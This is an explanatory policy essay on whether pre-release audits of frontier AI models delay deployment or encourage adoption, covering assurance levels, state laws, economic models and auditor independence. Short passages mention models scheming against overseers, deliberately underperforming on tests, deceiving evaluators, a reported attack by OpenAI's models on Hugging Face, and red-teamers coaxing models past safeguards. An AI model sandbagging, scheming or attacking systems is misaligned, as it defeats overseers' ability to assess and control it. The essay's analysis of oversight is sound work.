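# Does auditing AI systems before release slow deployment or make it possible?

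## What a pre-deployment audit is, and what it could slow

A pre-deployment audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and of its developer's safety claims, against stated standards before release. Other industries have long had similar checks. Accountants examine a company's books on behalf of its investors, and laboratories test electrical goods before they go on sale. In AI, the debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. A few companies build these models, and many other firms and public bodies build products on them, so a flaw in one model can spread to many products.

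Policymakers, developers and researchers disagree about how pre-deployment audits affect the pace at which people get to use AI. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from people using "audit" for anything from a few days of test questions to an ongoing inspection of a whole company, and "slow" for several different things.

### From training to release

In a hypothetical case, a large developer trains a model for weeks or months on huge amounts of text and other data, saving copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Even at this stage, the developer can track perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts the next fragment of text. But *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practice, says that many standard tests may reveal little until further training, called fine-tuning, has taught the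 model to follow instructions.

The developer then looks for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The easiest method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, testers can often stop there. Otherwise, they test it for a particular skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as practical laboratory work. The most demanding method is a simulation in which novices attempt a stand-in for the real process, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare the success rates. Several developers tie the results to safety frameworks, published in advance, that set out the safeguards each dangerous capability requires.

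By this time the developer's own staff may be using the model to write code or do research. This internal deployment can begin well before the public sees the model.

Some developers let outsiders test a model shortly before launch. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The developer adjusts its safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, and usually publishes a system card, a report on the system's properties and risks. It then releases the model, either to everyone at once or in a staged release, which starts with a few vetted users and widens in steps.

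The system keeps changing after the audit. The developer may connect it to new tools, loosen a filter or route some users to a cheaper variant, so a finding about the version assessors saw in March may not hold for the one on sale in May.

### Who checks, and what they check

An evaluation is any test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as the simulation with novices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to make evaluations measure what the assessor wants to measure. In red-teaming, testers try to break the safeguards, for example by coaxing the model into giving instructions it should refuse. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as that the developer used as much computing power in training as it reported.

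An audit draws on all of these and also examines records, safeguards and decisions, so that a qualified party can vouch for the developer's statements or its compliance with a standard. A developer can therefore fail an audit even if its model does well on every evaluation, perhaps because managers skipped their own release checklist.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know the model best and have the most computing power to test it, but they also want to launch it. Third-party assessors are more independent, though rarely completely so. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, but it reviews and approves what assessors publish. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the non-profit METR investigated the 2026 attack by OpenAI's models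 on the AI company Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of model credits that OpenAI paid for. Government testers do not need the developer's money, but they do need its cooperation, since hardly any can compel access.

Among private assessors, METR focuses on how far models can work on their own, Apollo Research on scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers), SecureBio on biology and Irregular on cybersecurity. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in testing safeguards. The two most prominent government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to do the same (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed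 frontier AI national security testing*).

### Access and the four levels of assurance

How much any of these bodies can establish depends heavily on the access the developer gives it. The minimum is black-box access, which means typing requests and reading answers through the public interface, like any customer. A version of the model without safeguards is more informative, because safeguards can make it hard to tell whether the model is refusing a request or is unable to fulfill it. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before answering, may show that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI reports giving some assessors of its GPT-5 model either a version without safeguards or access to reasoning traces.

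Gray-box access gives an assessor a partial view of a system's workings, while white-box access extends to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An assessor may also want training logs, incident reports, minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, and interviews with the staff who attended it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most assessors had only the access that ordinary users have.

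The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for assessors, so they have a stake in the field. They worry most that an auditor can assess one product correctly but misjudge the company, for instance by clearing the flagship chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally.

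| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, reasoning traces, some internal documents, key staff | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals, sample logs, decision records, staff across departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
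| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Sample conclusions give a better sense of the scale. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure.

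AAL-1 describes the best practice as of January 2026, not typical practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, and they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment. They concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries, and that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Much of the argument over how audits affect deployment is therefore a forecast, based mostly on evidence from lighter evaluations.

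### What is voluntary and what the law requires

In the United States, outside checks before release remain largely voluntary. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). In September, the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that includes an independent outside auditor or evaluator for each company's controls. The accord creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) thinks this gap could let two companies meet the same commitment with very unequal rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells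 accredited AI assurance, but the objection still seems fair.

Legal duties now exist in three US states and the European Union:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reports that cover third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- New York's RAISE Act likewise makes developers assess and disclose their risks but, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, neither it nor the California law requires an annual independent audit.
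- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require one, and that duty begins on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.
- Parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk, which puts them, in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), alongside the California and New York laws and short of the Illinois one.

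Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois audit checks each year whether the company complies with the act. Before deploying a new model, a developer must have a transparency report ready, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. So even the strictest of the three state laws does not appear to require an auditor's approval before a developer deploys a particular model.

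States are also starting to regulate the auditors. California plans to certify independent verifiers by 2028, and a companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone outside a state registry from offering AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. SB 53 follows a general approach called "trust but verify," in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies get the means to check them. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy first outlined this approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

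### Three meanings of "slow"

Most plainly, slowing deployment means that one release comes later. An audit causes this only when it is the binding constraint, meaning that it finishes after all other launch work. Say the audit takes *A* weeks from the day a near-final checkpoint exists, and all other launch work takes *L* weeks from the same day. The delay is then *A* − *L* weeks if that number is positive and zero otherwise. A four-week audit alongside three weeks of other work delays the release by one week. A staged release makes the delay harder to measure, because vetted users may get the model on the original date while everyone else waits.

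"Slow" can also mean fewer releases each year. Delaying each release doesn't necessarily reduce the number. A developer that launches four models a year can launch each one a week late and still launch four, provided it can train the next model while auditors examine the last. The number falls if audits use resources the next model also needs, such as safety staff or computing power, or if the developer skips minor versions because of the expense.

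An audit could also increase adoption, meaning the number of hospitals, banks, agencies and other organisations that end up using the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stays current for twelve months and that a fixed set of organisations uses it from the first day. A one-month delay would remove a twelfth of the total use. If the audit led about 9% more organisations to adopt the model (12 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.09), total use over the year would be the same as without the delay. Real adoption builds up gradually, so the figure is only indicative, but a later launch and wider use are compatible.

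The debate includes four positions, which concern more than one kind of slowness. Some people argue that audits keep useful products from those who would benefit, because they delay releases and add costs that lead developers to release less. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, argue that wide adoption in high-stakes settings depends on credible outside checks. A third, more sceptical view is that the real limit is the tests themselves. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Still others argue that a check just before public release comes too late, because serious risks can arise during training and internal deployment. They think developers should check earlier or deliberately slow development.

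## The case that audits hold back useful deployment

Most people who argue that checks hold back useful products are thinking of a government review that a model must pass before release. The White House was considering one in May 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, talked of requiring advanced systems to be "proven safe," much as drugs are. Castro (2026) replied in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers often build a model in months, while federal reviews take far longer. Castro works at the Center for Data Innovation, one of several think tanks whose analysts objected that month.

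Few of these critics oppose testing itself. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, wants CAISI to continue its voluntary tests. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggest that developers volunteer models with materially new capabilities for testing two or three weeks before release. So some of the critics' arguments apply only to compulsory checks, while others apply to any audit that finishes after the rest of the launch work.

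The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, directs its AI office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

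The strategy is weaker evidence against pre-deployment audits than it may seem, because the 30 days start at public release. The long delays Hegseth wants to remove are mainly the government's own. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud. A one-month audit before release would be short by comparison. It might save time if the department accepted the auditor's results in place of some of its own tests, although the memo doesn't provide for that.

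### What users lose while they wait

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objects that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who need them. Each day they wait, users lose the new model's advantages over their current one. That loss can be small. OpenAI describes Terra, the mid-sized model in the series, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a customer who had to wait for Terra mostly missed out on the lower price. The loss is larger, and much harder to estimate, for a laboratory that needs the flagship model's better performance in genomics.

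Software security is the critics' best example, because delaying a release can itself be unsafe. Castro points out that attackers routinely exploit unpatched software without advanced AI. A model that finds flaws and writes patches could fix some of that software. OpenAI judged its flagship, Sol, better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If that is right, a month's delay could leave more systems exposed than it protects.

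But developers can give defenders the model while everyone else waits. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than the attackers, and need it first, because if everyone starts together the attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Anthropic has already tried this with Mythos, which it first gave to 20 organisations, later expanding the group to 150, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, days after delaying its next model, Astra, over the hacking abilities it had shown in safety tests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

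Staged access is less helpful to the small businesses and local governments that Ball and Frazier consider least prepared, which are unlikely to be on the list for early access. It doesn't help a school or a genomics laboratory at all. Delay harms these users whether the audit is voluntary or compulsory.

Delays also cost developers money. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay shortens that window. Ball has since announced a move to OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His argument works best when a delay affects only one company. If every frontier developer waits a month, rival models also arrive a month later, so the window starts later but is not much shorter.

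### Late models or fewer models

Audits do far less damage by delaying each model than by reducing the number of models. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days and an audit takes 30. If the developer can work on the next model during the audit, each model arrives 30 days late, but the developer still releases about four a year. If the developer has to wait for the audit to finish, it releases a model only every 120 days, or about three a year.

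| Model | No audit | Audit alongside the next model's development | Audit blocks the next model's development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2nd | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 240 |
| 4th | Day 360 | Day 390 | Day 480 |
| 8th | Day 720 | Day 750 | Day 960 |

If work on the next model continues during the audit, users get each model 30 days late. If that work has to wait until the audit ends, the delay grows by 30 days with each model, so the eighth arrives 240 days late. In an intermediate case, the audit might occupy enough engineers to add 10 days to the next model's development, which would lengthen the interval between models from 90 days to 100 and reduce the number released over a given period by a tenth.

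The 30-day lag is enough to support the complaint that users wait for benefits, but the larger claim that audits slow innovation depends on the lower rate, because a constant lag doesn't compound. An essay in Lawfare argues in general terms that new ideas build on old ones, so a slower rate of innovation today means slower progress later.

An audit rule would lower the rate of releases if it stopped a developer from working on its next model, or from using the new one internally to help build it. OpenAI already imposes a check of this sort on itself, and required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company (OpenAI). Requiring a new audit for every minor update could also lower the rate, as could a shortage of evaluators. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every 90 days, there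 would be about 20 a year, and a single government team that spent 30 days on each could audit only 12. The backlog would grow every year, even if each company kept developing its next model during audits. An annual audit of the whole company, like the one Illinois will require, need not delay any particular release.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law, proposes rules meant to avoid most of these problems. It would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models, but would set a legal deadline and thresholds for re-testing later versions. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would rule out delays like the five to nine years that Castro says aircraft safety reviews take, or the long delays associated with drug approval.

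Khan, who reviewed the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the check would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension, or enough funding for CAISI to finish on time. The funding seems more necessary to me, since extensions alone would only lengthen the queue.

### The burden on small firms

An audit's price depends only partly on the developer's size, so small companies pay a larger share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit would cost 3–6% of annual revenue for a start-up earning $10 million, but less than 0.01% for a company earning $10 billion. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) concludes that the cost of checks before release would protect incumbents such as OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors. Lyons was therefore not surprised that OpenAI's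 chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but doesn't doubt that Altman's safety concerns are genuine.

One reply is to exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, whatever models they build. OpenAI's plan would cover only the most capable systems. Under either approach, a start-up that builds a hospital scheduling tool on someone else's model would not have to pay for an audit.

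Khan accepts that narrow targeting is easier on small firms than a uniform rule, but warns that the audit becomes a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to join the frontier. How much that matters depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. A firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the fee. Lost time and unfamiliar rules may be a bigger obstacle, particularly if the firm can't read the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by August 1 and showed it to selected companies, but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations have asked for the framework to be published, which would help newcomers more than a lower audit fee would.

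A small firm can decline a voluntary audit, unless its customers insist on one.

### Power over approval

Loesel worries about what officials could demand once a developer needs their permission to earn revenue from a finished model. They might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where regulators in 2022 began making internet platforms register their algorithms. In 2023 they added security assessments for public generative AI services, and over time they began withholding approval until a model met both their ideological and safety requirements.

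This argument is about compulsory approval, but a nominally voluntary process can give officials similar power. The June executive order says it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), considers that clause the most important in the order. Within weeks of the order, export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño thinks it may be worse than formal licensing, under which officials would at least have to publish their reasons and hear appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto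 Licensing System*, also considers the process voluntary in name only.

Much of this objection is to unchecked discretion, which clear rules could reduce. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames the improvised controls on the lack of regulation, and Londoño also wants Congress to write a statute. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting but concedes that it would concentrate power in the executive branch. Sexton proposes that decisions to block a model be transparent, time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

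OpenAI's plan goes further and gives CAISI no power to block a release. That removes most of CAISI's leverage over developers, but also the only way to stop a release outright. Khan points out that a developer could disclose a warning and release the model anyway, and that liability would not undo a catastrophe. Senate negotiators have taken the opposite approach in a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

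An independent regulator would be a natural compromise, but the Supreme Court has made one harder to create. Zvi reports that its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. Ball would prefer that elected governments decide how safe is safe enough and that private technical bodies, under government supervision, judge whether a developer meets that standard. This would give politicians less direct control over individual releases. But auditors paid by the companies they check could become rubber stamps, as Sexton notes of a similar proposal.

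### Rivals who do not wait

Finally, Castro argues that American rules bind American companies while developers elsewhere keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. The risk-analysis firm RANE likewise warns that limits on releases could help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

According to Loesel, Chinese developers also need approval before offering a service to the public at home, which partly answers the concern about foreign competition. Zvi adds that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were at the same level. A US rule would not have to favour foreign companies in the US market either, because Sexton would apply it to any developer that wants to release a frontier model there. Some rivals also depend on American releases. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's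 outputs for training, and a later release would delay that kind of copying too.

How much of its lead a developer loses again depends on whether audits only delay its models or also reduce how many it can produce. Suppose it leads a foreign rival by 180 days, both produce a new model every 90 days, and only the leader faces a 30-day audit. If the audit runs alongside the next model's development, the lead drops to 150 days and stays there. If work on the next model has to wait for the audit, the lead shrinks by 30 days with each model and is gone after the sixth, in just under two years. A developer could abandon voluntary audits before then, but not compulsory ones.

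Open-weight models are a harder objection to answer, because a rule on commercial releases cannot easily stop people from downloading them. If these models trail the frontier by six months, keeping a dangerous capability off the US market gives defenders at most about six months before attackers can get it elsewhere. Ball and Frazier think that even two or three weeks of warning would help defenders, so six months could be very useful if defenders get the model early and use the time to patch.

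## The case that wide deployment depends on audits

A hospital may take a year after a model's release to decide whether to use it. Its managers have to judge whether the model is reliable enough to handle patient records, who would be liable for a mistake, and whether an insurer would pay. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible outside audits would make these decisions easier and lead more organisations to adopt AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The extra customers could make up for a short delay to the release.

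### How an audit could lead more buyers to adopt

The simplest saving is in due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before signing a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 hospitals are considering the same model and that a proper check would cost each of them $50,000. Together they would spend $10 million, mostly on repeating the same tests. If one audit cost $500,000 and each hospital spent $5,000 reading the report and trying the model on its own records, the total would be $1.5 million. More hospitals would probably buy the model. A small hospital that expects to gain $30,000 from it would not spend $50,000 on checks, but it might spend $5,000.

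The hospital would still need that last $5,000 of testing, because an audit of a general-purpose model can't show how well the model summarises that hospital's notes. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk sectors also need their own checks, but they argue that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

Legal uncertainty is another reason to hold back. It isn't yet clear what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, so a court could decide in three years that a bank was negligent to adopt a model today. An audit would give the bank dated evidence that it relied on a recognised independent assessment. But it could also hurt the bank's defence if the report described a weakness that the bank then ignored.

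Insurers have a similar problem. They lack good data on AI risks, and some have started to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply that data and let insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the co-authors work, has proposed an underwriting standard of this kind.

An audit could help a government agency choose between bidders whose safety claims look similar. The paper calls for governments to require audits for the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. The Department of War's January strategy takes the opposite approach.

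Finally, an audit may find a fault while it is still easy to fix. Before release, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter. After release, every customer that has built software on the model may have to retest that software, and some may stop using the model. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Preventing a public failure can also protect competitors, since an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant can set back a whole industry.

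### The market for lemons

Brundage and colleagues also warn of adverse selection, in which careful developers bear higher costs while careless ones make the same claims for less. The economist George Akerlof explained the basic problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

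Suppose half of all AI systems are sound and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are faulty and would cost the buyer 60 in damage. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 20, the average of 100 and −60. If a sound system costs 40 to supply, its developer won't sell it at that price. Buyers can work out that only faulty systems remain, so they buy nothing, even though each sound system is worth 60 more than it costs to supply.

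Now suppose that an audit costing 10 reveals which systems are sound. The developer of a sound system needs a price of at least 50 to cover its costs, and buyers will pay up to 100, so they can agree on a price in between.

This assumes that the audit never passes a faulty system or fails a sound one, and that buyers believe the result and receive the version the auditor examined. The first assumption is the least realistic. Suppose instead that every developer applies and every sound system passes, but the audit catches only a fraction *d* (its detection rate) of the faulty ones. A buyer will then pay up to (100 − 60(1 − *d*)) ÷ (1 + (1 − *d*)) for a system that has passed.

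| Detection rate | Share of passed systems that are sound | Most a buyer will pay | Can sound systems sell at 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20 | No |
| 50% | 67% | 47 | No |
| 60% | 71% | 54 | Yes |
| 80% | 83% | 73 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | Yes |

The audit restores trade only if it catches at least 55% of faulty systems, or about 66% if it also wrongly fails a fifth of the sound ones. A lower rate would be enough if the fee deterred developers who expected to fail. An imperfect audit can therefore restore trade, but a weak one only adds a cost of 10. These thresholds don't establish whether current tests are accurate enough.

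How much a buyer stands to lose matters as much as accuracy. If a faulty system costs the buyer only 10, as it might for someone drafting emails, the average system is worth 45 and sound ones sell without an audit. This may be why consumers didn't wait for audits. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after launch. The lemons argument therefore applies mainly to hospitals, banks and other buyers with a lot to lose.

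Even those buyers know more than the ones in the example. They can look at a developer's track record, ask for a warranty, or try a system for a month, which should expose most of the common faults. They need an auditor more for rare but serious faults, such as a weakness that only a skilled attacker would find, though auditors are also more likely to miss those.

### Economic models of waiting and testing

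Economists have also asked how quickly society should adopt AI when nobody knows how harmful it will be. Their answers depend heavily on how people learn about the harms.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it could not switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that the technology is safe, however much they use it. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt slowly, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and to speed up later.

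In the paper's main illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because a more capable technology can do more damage.

Taken alone, this is an argument for delay. But waiting is the only way to learn in this model, and an audit might be quicker. With the same numbers, it takes about 16 years without a disaster for the estimated chance of harm to fall from 20% to 10%. A clean result from a test with a detection rate of 56% would reduce it by the same amount at once, and so justify earlier adoption. However, Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as mass unemployment, disinformation and damage to students' learning,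 which an audit of a single model is unlikely to detect.

Gans considers the case in which harms come to light only through use, and wider use makes them easier to notice. If people can also stop using the system, they have reason to adopt it sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance it also does damage of 4 in each, and that second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. Releasing it to everyone brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But people then learn whether the system is harmful and can keep using it only if it isn't, which makes the second period worth 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) and gives an overall expected gain of 0.43.

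The alternative is to test the system in a laboratory for the first period and release it only if the test finds no harm. In this example, that does better than immediate release only if the test's detection rate is above about 75%. A much shorter test could be worthwhile at a lower rate, so the argument is much stronger against year-long reviews than against audits that take a few weeks.

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, people who expect AI to do more good than harm should adopt it more cautiously than they would if they had no prospect of learning more. Those who expect more harm than good may still want to adopt a little, to learn.

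Laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, as they often do for drugs and buildings, and less well when the harm depends on how people react. For example, a test might show that a chatbot makes school assessments harder to run, but not whether students eventually learn more with it as a tutor. Gans would still like better laboratory tests, because they could be the cheapest way to learn about harms.

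A trial with a limited number of real users is a compromise between laboratory testing and full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that decides how novel a system to build and can run such a trial first. The trial reveals harms to the public, most of which the developer would otherwise ignore. Requiring a regulator's approval isn't enough, because developers still build systems that are too risky. Making them pay for all the harm would work, but companies can't pay unlimited damages. If damages are capped at revenue, combining a compulsory trial with liability comes close to the ideal, as long as the trial is short compared with the system's useful life. The trial wastes time when there is little uncertainty to begin with.

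One result in that paper supports the adoption argument more directly. The ideal policy can produce more novel systems than an unregulated market would, because society can risk trying bolder designs if it reliably withdraws the bad ones.

In a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) change their recommendation. They now assume that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, which can't observe what developers really believe. Under this assumption, liability no longer works well, because an overconfident developer doesn't expect to have to pay. They recommend instead that the regulator let systems with little uncertainty go straight to release, limit the others to a trial, and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw them. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of such a trial.

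The case for approval is stronger in this version, but partly because the model starts after the developer has built the system, so it doesn't address the earlier concern that developers would choose to build something too risky. It also assumes that a release can be reversed. If it can't, the regulator has to allow or forbid the system at the start.

Both versions support checks before full release, but the check is closer to a staged release than to a few weeks of work by an auditor. An auditor might contribute by confirming that the developer reported the trial's results honestly. None of these models includes buyers who don't buy because they can't judge a system's quality, so we can use them to judge whether testing is good policy, but not whether it would persuade a reluctant hospital to buy.

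### Whether buyers would use the results

An audit affects a buyer's decision only if someone acts on the findings. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the developer's board would receive the full report, and outsiders would usually get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. A busy manager might look only for the word "audited". Financial auditors have long had this problem, because much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest. A hospital could similarly mistake a clean report on cyberattacks for evidence that a model gives good medical advice.

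An insurer could read an audit report once and offer a lower premium to thousands of customers, or a procurement office could read it for a whole government. This saves each buyer from having to read the report, but it works only if the insurer or office checks what the audit covered. Surveys and insurers' records could show whether they do.

More fundamentally, even buyers who understand an audit may not care about it, because the harm would fall on other people. In the 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, users pay less for a system they expect to harm them, but not for one they expect to harm strangers. If users also overlook harms to themselves, the developer has even less reason to run a trial.

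The adoption argument is weaker for the outside testing that exists today. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors who receive non-public information from developers mostly examine biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by models. A hospital has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to a bioterrorist. It might care if it feared that misuse elsewhere would lead the government to withdraw the model. But it would probably be more interested in how often the model makes mistakes, which Brundage and colleagues include in the broader audit they propose.

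Buyers also have no influence over a developer that isn't selling anything. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which doesn't prioritise releasing products.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract. In the lemons example, suppose competition for clients gradually lowers the detection rate from 80% to 40%. Once buyers notice, the most they will pay for an audited system falls from 73 to 40. Developers need at least 50 to sell a sound system, so the market collapses again. Lenient auditing therefore hurts careful developers as well as buyers, although each developer may still prefer a lenient auditor for its own system.

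OpenAI does not tie the auditor's fee to the result, which prevents the crudest form of this problem. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work or continued access to the developer's models.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and charged them equally, would get 20% of its fees from each. It could take on other kinds of clients to reduce that share, or regulators could set a higher limit for AI. Raising the limit is easier, but it would leave most of the auditor's financial dependence in place.

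Brundage and colleagues discuss several other ways to pay auditors:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if an audit underestimates a risk they cover.
- A regulator could pay from a common fund.
- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay.
- An industry body or an independent organisation could collect a levy from developers.

They don't recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Insurers look promising for ordinary accidents, but they have less reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy's limit. Capped liability creates a similar problem in the economic models. A levy would achieve little if each developer could still choose the most lenient auditor, so who appoints the auditor may matter more than who pays.

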